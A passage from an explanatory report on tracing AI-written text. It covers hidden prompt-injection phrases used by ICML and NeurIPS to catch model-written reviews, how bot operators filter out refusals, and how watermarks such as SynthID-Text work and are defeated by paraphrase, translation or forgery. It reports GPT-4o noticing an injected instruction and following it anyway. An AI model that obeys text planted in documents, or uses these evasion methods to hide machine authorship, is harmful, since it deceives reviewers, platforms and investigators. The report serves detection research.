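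The guarantee covers people who wrote their reviews without using a model or seeing the hidden instruction. It doesn't show how much of a flagged review came from a model, and Agarwal and colleagues claimed only that the reviewer had used one "at some point when composing the review".

### What the phrases missed

The same organisers wrote that the measure was not difficult to get around, and that people had known about it for almost the entire review period. They expected it to catch only the most careless reviewers, those who uploaded a PDF and pasted in the result.

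The phrases probably missed several times as many violators as they caught. After the conference, Kim and colleagues anonymously surveyed reviewers, leaving out those already caught. Of 732 respondents who said they had been under the strict policy, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a model. About 11,000 reviewers worked under that policy, so if the respondents were typical, the phrases caught fewer than one in five of those who broke it. The respondents chose to take part and may not have been typical, but a separate check also suggests that the phrases missed many violators. Pangram, the detector that NewsGuard uses, classified only about half of sampled reviews of strict-policy papers as human-written.

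Much of the gap may be unrelated to evasion. The surveyed reviewers most often used models to edit their own writing, and a reviewer who pastes in only a draft doesn't give the model the hidden instruction. Others used a model to understand the paper and then wrote the review themselves. Both uses broke the strict policy, but neither would normally leave a phrase behind. In the classroom version that *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes, a student who retypes the assignment also leaves out the hidden text, so an essay without the mark could still have been written by a chatbot.

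Rao and colleagues tested some ways to evade the phrases, using models from 2024 and 2025. When a second model paraphrased the review, a made-up citation survived 94% to 100% of the time, but a planted opening sentence never did. When asked whether the paper contained hidden instructions, GPT-4o found 19% of the instructions to include a citation. In some cases it pointed out the instruction and then followed it anyway when asked for a review. Cutting off the last page, where the instruction usually was, would have worked better. Moving the instruction to an earlier page guards against that, but then the phrases appeared in only 46% of reviews in one trial and 21% in another.

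Newer models may behave differently. The method depends on a model obeying text that it finds in a document, a security weakness known as *prompt injection*. An attacker could use it to take control of somebody's AI assistant, so providers have good reason to fix it, and every improvement makes hidden instructions less useful to a conference. Several respondents to the ICML survey praised the test but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get round it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of 230 publications and institutional records, found that how quickly people adapt is one of the less well-documented parts of the subject.

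### NeurIPS 2026 and the objections about trust

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a machine learning conference, also hid instructions in its papers in 2026, as The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports. The NeurIPS handbook (2026) forbids reviewers to share a submission with any model the conference hasn't approved. It also describes a planned experiment in which reviewers could use an approved model for some of their papers and no model for the rest.

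Several reviewers objected publicly. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that "a trap that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would leave the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Shah, who had shared ICML's method with the NeurIPS team, replied that the approach was "viable and feasible". He said researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it because they were tired of reviewers pasting in machine-written text.

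The hidden text also caused trouble for people who had done nothing wrong, though Shah may well be right about the general mood. Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the instructions visible in one paper. He assumed its authors had put them there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit. He suspects other reviewers made the same mistake and didn't correct it. The organisers said they were telling every reviewer who noticed the text not to penalise the paper.

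Auer's assumption was reasonable, because some authors plant prompts even though NeurIPS bans it. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, reports that at least seventeen papers contained hidden prompts, typically asking for a favourable review. In November, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that such prompts were still reaching published papers. A statistical guarantee protects reviewers from false accusations, but it doesn't protect an author whose reviewer finds the text the conference planted and blames the author for it.

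The NeurIPS phrases may also have offered reviewers weaker protection than ICML's. A person might easily write either of the examples The Transmitter gives, "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper". Atito found the same prompt in all four of the papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own. If every paper asked for the same phrases, there was no random draw, and Rao and colleagues' guarantee would not apply. Reviewers could also warn each other about a shared prompt more easily. The organisers declined to discuss the details, saying this would make the method less effective, so they may have used other phrases that nobody noticed. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published results by early December 2026, and it's unclear how many reviewers it caught.

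### Would the same thing work on bots?

The most encouraging result for built-in traces is that ICML caught 506 people with a method they could have read about, even though many had a lot to lose because their own papers were under review. Publicity evidently doesn't make everyone careful, and some bot operators would probably be just as careless about a trace a provider had announced.

Botnet operators have much more reason than reviewers to build a filter, though. The average ICML reviewer wrote about five reviews, and hardly anyone would write software to clean up so few. Fox8's operator could have protected more than a thousand accounts with one filter. On the other hand, a reviewer who pastes in a model's answer may glance at it, so the ICML phrases had to look natural enough to escape notice. An automated botnet with no filter would post even a very conspicuous phrase.

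A bigger difference is that at ICML the conference that read the reviews also planted the phrases. It prepared every PDF, knew which pair of phrases to look for in each review, and needed no help from any provider, so the test could work on any model that followed the instruction, including one running on a reviewer's own computer. A provider's built-in trace would work only on that provider's models, but it would not depend on a security weakness, because the provider would have trained the model to produce it.

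Investigators could try something closer to the ICML method by writing posts for bots to answer, each asking for a different random phrase. An account that replied with the right phrase would probably be passing posts to a model. But people can see an instruction in an ordinary post, and some would play along for fun. The guarantee depends on human writers not knowing which phrase was drawn, so it would apply here only if investigators found a way to hide the instruction from people.

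Even a well-hidden challenge can only reach bots that read other people's posts. Bad Grammar replied to strangers' posts on Telegram, so an investigator could have put a challenge in a post there. An investigator had no comparable way to get a challenge to the model through the Bangladeshi operator's script.

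## How easily can an operator filter the trace out?

An operator's program receives a refusal before the public can see it, so the operator always has a chance to stop it. Adding a check for refusals takes little effort, and even less now that providers label many of them to help honest developers.

### Four kinds of check

The simplest filter discards any reply that contains a phrase from a list of common refusal phrases. It costs practically nothing to run, but it misses refusals that use none of those phrases. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens. They asked 32 models to design toxins and had two people label 200 of the replies as refusals or answers. A list of 31 phrases, one of three automatic methods they tried, found 53 of the 94 refusals. Most of the refusals it missed were worded indirectly.

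A classifier, a model trained to sort texts into categories, handles indirect language better. The one Quan and colleagues chose runs on a single graphics processor and found 87 of the 94. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, can do the job without special training and made the fewest mistakes overall, but it needs a paid call for every reply, which the team considered too expensive for its roughly 20,000 replies.

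| Check | Refusals caught (of 94) | Answers wrongly discarded (of 106) | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 31 phrases | 53 (56.4%) | 4 | Practically none |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 87 (92.6%) | 13 | One graphics processor |
| GPT-4o as judge | 84 (89.4%) | 2 | One paid call per reply |

Unlike researchers, a bot operator has little reason to worry about wrongly discarding an answer, because the program can request another comment. *sudoLLM* (2025) rejects word matching because the method mistakes sympathetic medical answers that begin "I am sorry to hear about" for refusals. A botnet would lose only one comment to the same mistake. An operator can therefore use a long, crude list of phrases, or set a classifier to discard anything doubtful, and catch more refusals than these figures suggest.

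An operator can also have a second model rewrite every reply before publication, which requires another model call per post. The rewriter doesn't detect refusals, so detection accuracy doesn't apply. Changing the wording is enough to remove some traces, such as the planted opening sentences in Rao and colleagues' test. If the first model refuses, the account may still post a puzzling apology, but nobody could find it by searching for the original words.

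A human reader is the most expensive check. At five seconds a post, one person would need about 180 hours to read 130,000 posts. People also disagree about what counts as a refusal. Quan's two labellers agreed on 90.5% of replies. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) had three people label 450 replies, and pairs agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of them. The disputes were over borderline cases, such as a model asking for more details before recommending a restaurant, so these rates don't show that people are no better than software at catching clear refusals. Hardly any reader would let "I cannot comply with this request" through.

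### Why word matching looks good in some studies and bad in others

Published figures for how often word matching agrees with human labels range from 68% to over 95%. The lowest comes from *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), in which a phrase list raised no false alarms on 50 replies but caught only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier caught 84%. Quan and colleagues found 77.5% agreement. Joad and colleagues found 90.0% for word matching and 96.3% for their classifier, counting only replies on which all the human readers agreed. *RULE* (2025), which trains models to decline certain questions, reports over 95% for a simple pattern matcher.

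Much of the difference probably comes from how well the list fits the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends word matching as easy to reproduce, but notes that it depends on refusals that follow a template. *RULE* applies its patterns to the output of its own training runs, while Quan and colleagues used one general list for 32 models. Classifiers can have the same problem. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that free refusal classifiers, trained on generic data, may miss how a particular application declines requests, so developers may need to train their own.

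A typical operator runs one or a few models and can read their refusals. These conditions are much closer to those in *RULE* than to those in Quan and colleagues' test. A list fitted to those refusals can still miss some. In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), hand-written rules labelled 24.5% of one model's replies as refusals, while a trained classifier labelled 29.5%. People checked 100 replies that the two methods had labelled differently, and 98 were refusals.

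These studies measure how well refusals can be recognised, whereas an operator wants to remove any text that gives the bot away, whether or not it is a refusal. Joad and colleagues asked a model how to get rid of bed bugs, and it replied that it couldn't give specific pest control advice "as I'm an AI" before offering some general help. The human readers couldn't agree on whether this was a refusal, but it would expose a bot. So would the fox8 account's joke about not paying taxes, which a refusal classifier wouldn't be expected to flag. A word match would catch both if the list contained the right phrases. It is the weakest of the automatic checks at recognising refusals in general, but it probably gives the best results for the effort against the kind of self-description that exposed fox8.

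### Refusals that arrive with a label

Providers attach a machine-readable label to refusals because a shop that uses a model to answer its customers doesn't want to show them a paragraph about content policy. The developer's program can check for the label and discard the reply without analysing its text. The three largest American providers each label refusals differently, and none labels every refusal.

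OpenAI's label covers refusals the model writes itself. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a developer can require replies in a fixed format, with a named field for each piece of information. If the model declines, its refusal arrives in a separate field called "refusal". A different code marks a reply that a content filter has cut short. The separate field can keep an operator from posting refusals even if they have never thought about the problem, because a program that reads only the comment field will find nothing there to post. An operator may also want a fixed format for ordinary reasons, such as getting headlines in batches of 15. The guide describes the refusal field for structured replies, so a bot that asks for plain text may still receive refusals as plain text.

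Anthropic runs classifiers that can stop Claude partway through a reply. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the operator's program then receives "refusal" as the stop reason, with the policy category and a short explanation in separate fields. The text is whatever Claude had written so far ("Hello.." in Anthropic's example). A program that ignored the stop reason would publish that fragment, and nobody could tell from it that a model had declined anything. But when Claude words the refusal itself, it arrives as ordinary text with no label. Fox8's leaks, which came from ChatGPT, were of this kind.

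When a Google filter blocks a request, a carelessly written program has even less to publish. Google's *Safety settings* describes an error with a reason code and no reply text. For Google Cloud, Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a code such as "SAFETY" and an empty content field. But the adjustable filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5, and the codes describe what the filters did. If Gemini itself writes that it can't help, the reply presumably looks to a program like any other finished answer.

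So the unlabelled refusals are mainly those that a model words itself in plain text. A trace in that wording could still catch an operator. But providers have good commercial reasons to label these refusals too, since unlabelled ones are a nuisance to honest developers. Anthropic already advises developers to have another Claude model retry a refused request automatically, so that the user sees an answer. A provider that wanted refusals to leak would have to withhold labels that its paying customers use, and those customers' users would see more of the policy text that the labels were meant to keep from them.

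### How little cleaning a realistic dataset needed

Since the fox8 study, Menczer has helped create the kind of posts a more careful operator would publish. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users to produce training data for bot detectors. The models received a description of each user and, in half of the set-ups, examples of the user's past conversations. The resulting dataset contains 263,594 pairs of real and generated messages in 17 languages.

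To make the generated messages harder to spot, the researchers removed about 0.2% of them for containing traces of the prompt. They also replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks with plain ones, unless the imitated user habitually used them. They avoided advanced methods for making text sound human, to keep the scenario simple and realistic.

Even a 0.2% rate could expose many accounts if nobody filtered the messages. If each message independently has a 0.2% chance of containing part of the prompt, an account that posts 150 messages has a 26% chance of revealing part of it at least once ($1-0.998^{150}$). An operator can prevent this with a few lines of code. The 0.2% rate doesn't show how often models refuse, because the team asked for ordinary comments, while fox8's operator often asked for abuse.

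The cleaning removed the obvious slips, but the messages could still be distinguished from human ones. The best detector that the team trained on this data scored 0.969 on messages from users it hadn't seen. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random machine-written message above a random human one, so guessing would give 0.5. Existing detectors scored at most 0.70. On fox8's tweets, the new detector scored only 0.714. An operator who has removed every telltale phrase therefore still runs some risk of detection, but from much weaker evidence than a posted refusal.

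### What gets past a filter

Here is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose that a botnet generates 130,000 posts, somewhat fewer than fox8 published, and that the model refuses 1% of the requests. The program receives 1,300 refusals. If its filter catches a share $c$ of them, the number that it publishes is

$$130{,}000 \times 0.01 \times (1-c)$$

A filter that catches 99% of the botnet's 1,300 refusals lets 13 through. At the rates that Quan and colleagues measured, their classifier would let through about 96 and their phrase list about 567. But if every refusal contains the same phrase, a filter that looks for that exact phrase catches them all.

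Varied wording therefore lets more refusals past an operator's filter, and 13 could be enough to expose a network whose accounts all link to the same websites, as fox8's did. But an investigator searching with the same list of phrases as the operator would miss those refusals too. The lists may well match, because investigators publish theirs. Yang and Menczer, for example, suggested that researchers search other sites for "I'm sorry, I cannot generate", and an operator could just as easily add that phrase to a filter.

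Investigators could instead use a classifier to look for oddly worded refusals, but false positives are a much bigger problem for them than for an operator. In Quan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2 of 106 ordinary answers. At that rate, a search through a million posts by other people would produce about 19,000 false positives alongside the 13 leaks. The real rate would probably be lower, because people on social media rarely write anything like a refusal. But even at one in a thousand, somebody would have to read about 1,000 false positives to find the 13 leaks.

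Uniform wording would make leaks easy to find. But if a provider adds a planted phrase to refusals that previously varied, an operator whose filter missed some of them can catch them all by searching for that phrase. The provider would gain leads on operators who don't filter, but lose the occasional leaks from those who do.

It is also hard to make a model refuse in uniform wording. *sudoLLM* instructed its models to decline unsafe requests with one set message, but they produced "a plethora of variations". A provider would have to train the phrase in more thoroughly or have its software insert it after the model has finished. Otherwise, an operator's exact-match filter would miss some variants, but so would an exact-match search for the trace.

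Under the slot code described earlier, refusal wording differs between customers but is the same in all of one customer's refusals. An operator can therefore learn what to block from a single example, while outside researchers would have no single phrase to search for.

### Will operators bother?

This applies only to operators who filter, and many evidently don't. Investigators were still finding leaked text in 2025, two years after Yang and Menczer predicted that future bots "will likely cease posting self-revealing tweets", because operators could add keyword filters or switch to models without safeguards. The comment that friga described in October 2026 consisted only of a prompt.

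Professional developers make the same mistake. In *Anthropic Stop Reasons in Production*, Anhaia describes a program that logged Claude's refusal as a normal answer and showed it to a user. Most of the programs Anhaia had seen treated all the API's stop reasons alike. It isn't surprising, then, that some spammers also fail to check the stop reason.

The continued leaks show that Yang and Menczer's prediction was too strong, but they can't show what share of operators filter, because an operator whose filter works doesn't appear in the evidence. Yang and Menczer acknowledged this when they wrote that other operators "may not be as careless" as fox8's. A trace in refusals would mostly catch operators who are new, hurried or running accounts they can cheaply replace. These operators can still do harm, but the trace would be least useful against a well-funded operation that tests its software,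 and a count of the networks exposed by the trace would overstate how careless the average operator is.

Announcing a built-in trace probably wouldn't make all operators filter sooner, judging by ICML's reviewers. In 2023, Yang and Menczer published the phrase that had exposed the botnet and explained how to block it, but other operators kept letting such phrases through.

However, a provider's announcement would also reach people who write bot software, a more dangerous audience, because it would have to appear where honest developers could find it, probably in the documentation that explains refusal labels. If one person adds a filter to a shared or commercial bot program, it protects everyone who uses the program, including operators who never check anything. AI coding tools could have a similar effect. Anthropic's sample code checks for the refusal label, so an operator who asks a model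 to write the posting script may well get the check without asking for it.

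## Would a statistical watermark survive where a phrase does not?

A keyword filter removes only the words on its list, so it would miss a statistical watermark, which the provider's software spreads over many small choices, such as whether to write "big" or "large". The text reads like ordinary prose to anyone without the key. But each choice is very weak evidence, so a detector may need a hundred tokens or more to find the watermark, whereas a reader can recognise "as an AI language model" in a second.

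### Green words and red words

Researchers often compare new watermarks with the green list, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. The watermarking software steps in just before the draw:

1. It uses a secret key and the previous token to set a random number generator.
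2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The same key and previous token always produce the same split.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus, $\delta$, to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws a token from the adjusted probabilities, and the process starts again.

The model can still produce a red token. The bonus usually leads to a green one when several words would do equally well, but it makes almost no difference when only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

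The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It rebuilds the split at each token, counts the green ones and computes

$$z = \frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $g$ is the number of green tokens, $T$ is the number of tokens the detector checks, and $\gamma$ is the share expected to be green by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text, so $z$ is how many standard deviations the count lies above the number expected by chance. In one example from the paper, a 36-token passage had 28 green tokens, compared with 9 expected by chance. The probability of this in unmarked text is about 6 in 100 trillion.

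Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as marked if $z$ is above 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=2$, they detected 98.4% of marked 200-token passages, in which about 80% of the tokens were green.

### Google's tournament

The watermark in Claude and Gemini, SynthID-Text, works differently. Google DeepMind published it in 2024. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate token a series of random scores, each 0 or 1. *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on auditing such systems, says the software generally uses the last four tokens.

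The software uses the scores to run a knockout tournament between candidate words, which the model draws from its usual probabilities. In each pair, the word with the higher first score advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The second round uses the second score, and so on until one word is left. The software can also calculate the tournament's effect on the probabilities without playing every match.

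When a match is between two different words, the winner's score is 0 only if both words scored 0, so it is 1 with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 in unmarked text. The detector looks for this excess over many words and rounds. *TextSeal* (2026) gives a test for the excess that has the same form as the green-list formula. If both candidates are the same word, the match has only one possible result and contributes no evidence.

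An advantage of the tournament is that each word keeps the overall probability the model gave it, because either of the two draws is equally likely to win if the key is random. A green-list bonus changes the overall probabilities by making unlikely words more likely. *Watermarking* reports that Google tested SynthID-Text on about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no statistically significant drop in user feedback.

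### Where providers use watermarks now

Google announced in May 2024 that it would watermark text from the Gemini app and website, according to Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024). Bots usually connect through an API, which the announcement didn't cover.

Claude's watermark covers the API. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text that the company adopted to comply with the EU's AI Act. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models, including several older ones, whose output is marked wherever Anthropic offers them. Six of the older models don't carry the mark reliably under all settings.

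OpenAI has its own watermarking method, textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that on 5 October the company announced it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. API customers anywhere can switch the watermark on, but it is off by default. A bot operator has no reason to switch it on, so for now a botnet like fox8 would get marked text from Claude and probably unmarked text from OpenAI.

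Neither company's mark identifies a customer. Anthropic says that its watermark and key reveal nothing about the user, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. A provider could try to encode a customer number in the watermark, but that takes much more text than showing whether a mark is present. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tested a version of SynthID-Text carrying a 16-bit message and recovered 87.2% of the individual bits, but the whole message only 15.8% of the time. A single wrong bit could point to the wrong customer, and a code for a million customers would need more than 16 bits.

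Outsiders can't easily confirm that a watermark is there. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, audited Claude without the key. In the basic test, a model copies a number and then chooses one of four fruits. If the model is watermarked, the fruit it chooses most often should change with the number. The test found no watermark on Claude Fable 5.1 in any of ten set-ups, although Anthropic says the model is watermarked.

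A redesigned test found a large shift in Fable's choices and much smaller shifts in two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. Desyatirikov still called the planned result inconclusive, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests and refused some numbers more often than others. An unmarked open-weight model also showed a shift as large as Fable's. Better evidence came later, when Anthropic marked the two Claude models and one of them developed a similar shift without refusing any requests.

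Researchers therefore depend on the providers' detectors. Anthropic offers its detector in private preview to organisations such as regulators, news media and fact-checkers, and OpenAI approves applicants case by case.

### One post is too short

The length of a typical post is a serious problem for any watermark. Suppose that $\gamma=0.5$ and that 70% of the tokens in a marked text are green. A text of 100 tokens then has 70 green ones where chance predicts 50, which just reaches the threshold:

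$$z=\frac{70-50}{\sqrt{100\times0.5\times0.5}}=\frac{20}{5}=4$$

A post of 25 tokens with the same share of green tokens reaches only $z=2$. An investigator who lowered the threshold to 2 would get about 23,000 false alarms per million unmarked posts. Keeping the threshold at 4 would limit the false alarms to about 30 per million, but a 25-token post would need at least 23 green tokens to be flagged. Fewer than 1% of marked posts would have that many.

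Twenty-five tokens is short but realistic. The posts that Trokhymovych and colleagues generated by imitating real users averaged 136 characters, perhaps 35 tokens in English. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open sources AI text watermarking for Gemini*, Google DeepMind says SynthID-Text can work on as few as three sentences, but many posts are shorter than that.

An investigator can get round the problem by scoring all of an account's posts together. With $k$ posts of 25 tokens, each 70% green, the expected score is

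$$z = 2\sqrt{k}$$

Four posts give an expected score of 4, although about half of such accounts would fall just short by chance. Nine posts give an expected score of 6, and about 98% of accounts would pass. Fox8's accounts had published about 93 posts each on average, excluding retweets and quotes. At 25 tokens a post, that is enough text to detect a much weaker mark, with only 55% of tokens green ($z\approx4.8$). Trokhymovych and colleagues similarly classify a user by averaging their detector's scores for the user's messages, though the detector doesn't rely on watermarks.

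Pooling also reduces the number of tests. If an investigator scores each of a million unmarked accounts once, instead of scoring every post, a threshold of 4 produces about 30 false alarms.

If a person writes half the text in the posts, the green share falls from 70% to 60%, and the investigator needs 400 tokens instead of 100. The investigator also has to decide which posts to pool before seeing their scores. Otherwise they could easily pick the posts that happen to have a high green share and "find" a mark in anyone's writing.

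### Refusals are a poor place for a watermark

A watermark needs a choice of words, and safety training leaves little choice in a refusal. Suppose that a model is 99% sure of each next word and that the rest of the probability is evenly divided between green and red words. With the bonus of $\delta=2$ that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used, only about 52% of its tokens would be green. For $\gamma=0.5$ and a green share of $p$, the number of tokens needed to reach $z=4$ is

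$$T=\frac{4}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

If 52% of the tokens are green, detecting the watermark requires 10,000 tokens. The most common fox8 refusal has roughly 50 tokens, so an investigator would need about 200 refusals of that length.

Fox8 published about a thousand policy refusals, but pooling them doesn't help much because the texts are nearly identical. Under the same key, the same pair of words always gets the same colour, so a second copy of a refusal adds no new evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once, because otherwise a person who kept repeating a phrase could be mistaken for a machine. If a thousand near-identical refusals contained 500 different word pairs, and 52% of them were green, the score would be only 0.9.

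A provider could train its model to vary the wording of its refusals more, which would leave room for a watermark but make refusals harder to search for. Since a refusal already suggests that a model wrote the text, a watermark would mainly help expose fakes, such as the error message someone forged on X in 2024, though that message was much too short to carry a reliable mark.

A watermark is more useful in ordinary answers than in refusals, because a model has many more ways to word a comment about cryptocurrency than to word an apology.

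### What survives editing

Recent tests usually report how many marked texts a detector finds when it wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked ones. At that rate, OpenAI's detector found about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics because it leaves less freedom in word choice. Changing 25% of the words reduced detection to 17%.

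The other results here come from research prototypes. *DMark* (2025) tests watermarks for diffusion language models, which don't have to generate words from left to right. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) watermarks text from models that send each token through different specialised parts of the network. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tries to improve the detector without changing the watermark.

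| Watermark or detector | Change to the text | Marked texts found, with about 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain, psychology, 200 tokens | None | About 80% |
| textGrain, psychology, 400 tokens | None | About 95% |
| textGrain | 25% of words changed | 17% |
| Green list in a diffusion model | 20% of tokens corrupted | 26–35% |
| New design for diffusion models | 20% of tokens corrupted | 83–88% |
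| Four designs for diffusion models | Paraphrase by a GPT model | 17–51% |
| Mark in two specialised-network models | Paraphrase | 34.9% and 57.0% |
| Baseline detector | Eight rounds of paraphrase | 24% |
| New detector | Eight rounds of paraphrase | 64% |

The tests vary too much in their texts and models to rank the watermarks, but paraphrase clearly defeats a watermark more often than a keyword filter does. In most of these tests, the detector misses about 40% to 80% of the marked texts after one paraphrase. The newer designs do better, sometimes by a wide margin. *AutoMark* (2026), which uses automated research to look for better watermarks, also found some that outperform existing ones after paraphrase in several models and languages. A provider that replaced its watermark every year or so might therefore keep getting better at detecting paraphrased text.

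Light editing does much less damage to the watermark in a long text than in a short post. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that, in a strict version of their watermark where every token is green, a 1,000-token text would still score about 6.3 after someone changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way possible. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of Claude's mark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it.

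Translation damages a watermark more because it replaces nearly every word. Rijo reports that OpenAI's mark mostly disappears when text is translated. An earlier OpenAI watermark had the same weakness, and the company called getting round it "trivial", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector*. But if a marked model does the translating, the new text carries that model's mark, so a journalist who has Claude translate a human-written article will end up with marked text.

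When marked text is mixed with human writing, detection depends heavily on which part of the document is scored. Suppose a document has 100 marked tokens, 70 of them green, followed by 900 tokens written by a person, half of them green. The whole document scores $z\approx1.3$, while the marked passage alone scores 4. *TextSeal* is designed to find such passages inside long documents. A detector that checks many passages has more chances of a false positive, so it needs a stricter threshold for each one.

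The 1% false positive rate in these tests is also far too high for searching social media, where a million unmarked posts would produce about 10,000 false alarms. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) warns that its threshold, set on unedited English, may not give the same false positive rate for paraphrases or for German and French. *WoE Wrote It?* tested paraphrases of unmarked texts, and its detector flagged at most 1.1% of them.

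### Forged watermarks

Someone could also cause a false positive on purpose. A forger who can imitate a watermark could make a person's own writing appear to come from a model, or get a provider blamed for abusive text that its model didn't write. If the provider uses a separate key for each customer, a forger could frame a particular account.

In *watermark stealing*, a forger collects a large sample of a model's output, uses it to estimate which words the key favours, and then writes new text to match. Knowing that a model is marked helps a forger prepare, and Desyatirikov gives this as one reason someone without the key might want to test for a mark.

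Making a watermark hard to remove conflicts with making it hard to forge. A mark that survives light editing will also survive a light edit that changes the meaning. If somebody deletes a crucial "not" from a harmless marked paragraph, the detector will still find the model's mark in a statement the model never made. Anthropic's guidance covers this possibility by noting that people may modify marked text, extract part of it or combine it with other material.

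A person may be able to frame someone without forging a watermark, by having Claude write an abusive message and publishing it under the other person's name. The watermark would be genuine, but it would be wrong to conclude that the named person had used Claude to write the message.

Restricting access to the detector is the simplest defence, because a forger then can't check whether an imitation works. Anthropic and OpenAI both currently do this, though OpenAI gives missed marks and false positives as its reasons. But a person accused because of a mark can't check the evidence either.

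Cryptographers have built a more open alternative, which hides a digital signature in the model's word choices. Only the provider can create the signature, but anyone can verify it. Studying the public detector would not enable a forger to sign a new text. But changing a signed text generally invalidates its signature, so editing is likely to remove this kind of mark more easily.

*Watermarking* proposes setting separate limits for two errors: attributing a text to a provider that didn't generate it, and ruling out a provider that did. A provider could then demand very strong evidence before attributing a text and accept more missed marks in return. This should protect ordinary writers, provided that their texts resemble the collections of marked and unmarked texts that the method compares them with. It offers much less protection against a forger who deliberately writes unmarked text that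 looks marked.

### Would it still catch careless operators?

Someone who expects a watermark and has another model available can often defeat it. Defenders of watermarks reply that many operators won't make the effort. In a discussion titled *Is Text Watermarking a Lost Cause?*, a commenter who had once analysed audio watermarks called them "a lost cause analytically, but viable socially and legally for quite some time". The commenter reasoned that the strength of evidence needed depends on its use, so a mark too weak for a court might be enough for a threatening letter or for enforcing an organisation's own rules.

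The carelessness of ICML's reviewers, and of operators whose bots still post their own prompts, supports this reply. An operator who doesn't check for refusals probably won't rewrite every post either. A watermark could also catch some more careful operators who filter out every refusal, because their ordinary posts would still carry the mark. If they use a second model to rewrite those posts, it has to be one without a watermark, or the new text will carry the second model's mark.

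The argument's weak point is that a careless operator may never have had marked text. OpenAI's API produces unmarked text by default, and so do most open-weight models, although some researchers are trying to store marks in the downloadable weights. Carelessness helps investigators only if the provider marks text by default, as Anthropic does.

Investigators also can't search for a watermark the way they searched for the phrase "as an ai language model". To find one, somebody has to collect the posts, group them by account and run them through a detector that the provider controls. Researchers who no longer have access to X's data can't do this on a large scale, but X could if providers gave it access to their detectors.

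Even then, most of the flagged accounts could belong to honest people. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts are bots and 50,000 belong to people who use a marked model to write or translate their posts. A perfect detector would flag all 51,000, and only about 2% of them would be bots. A watermark would be much more useful for a group of accounts that already looked suspicious. If fox8 had used a marked model, the researchers could have pooled the posts of all the accounts linking to the same three websites, including those that had never posted a refusal, and checked them for the watermark.

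## What happens when operators run open-weight models?

A provider's planted phrase or watermark appears only in text from that provider's models, so an operator can avoid it by using a different model. In 2024, two political networks switched from commercial models to open-weight ones. Investigators could follow the switch because both kept publishing text by mistake.

### A network that changed models in June 2024

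Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, described 686 X accounts that had together posted more than 130,000 times since early that year. The accounts posed as American conservatives and only replied to other people's posts. Many replies supported Donald Trump or attacked Democrats, and many others were about sports, which Linvill and Warren took to be camouflage. The accounts averaged about 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, but a typical reply still got several dozen views because it appeared under someone else's post.

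On 7 May 2024, one of the accounts replied to Senator Sherrod Brown with a greeting that included the words "I'm an AI language model trained by OpenAI". Linvill and Warren concluded that the network had initially used an OpenAI model. They are probably right, though open-weight models trained on ChatGPT's answers sometimes name OpenAI as their maker.

In June the network switched to Dolphin, an *uncensored model*, which is an open-weight model altered so that it seldom refuses. The researchers could tell because Dolphin's name kept appearing in the posts. The operator's instructions kept appearing too. Some posts ended with a note confirming that the text followed them, for instance that it stayed within the character limit or "does not mention Israel, as specified in the instructions". Others contained odd remarks about saving kittens, which matched instructions that Dolphin's creator had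 published on a blog. The network even posted a refusal, an apology for not writing a tweet because "it goes against my programming".

Investigators learned more from these leaked notes than from the OpenAI greeting, which pointed to the model's maker. The notes showed what the operator had asked for, including leaving Israel out of a post about border security. They would also get past many filters because they don't read like refusals.

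### CopyCop's move to its own server

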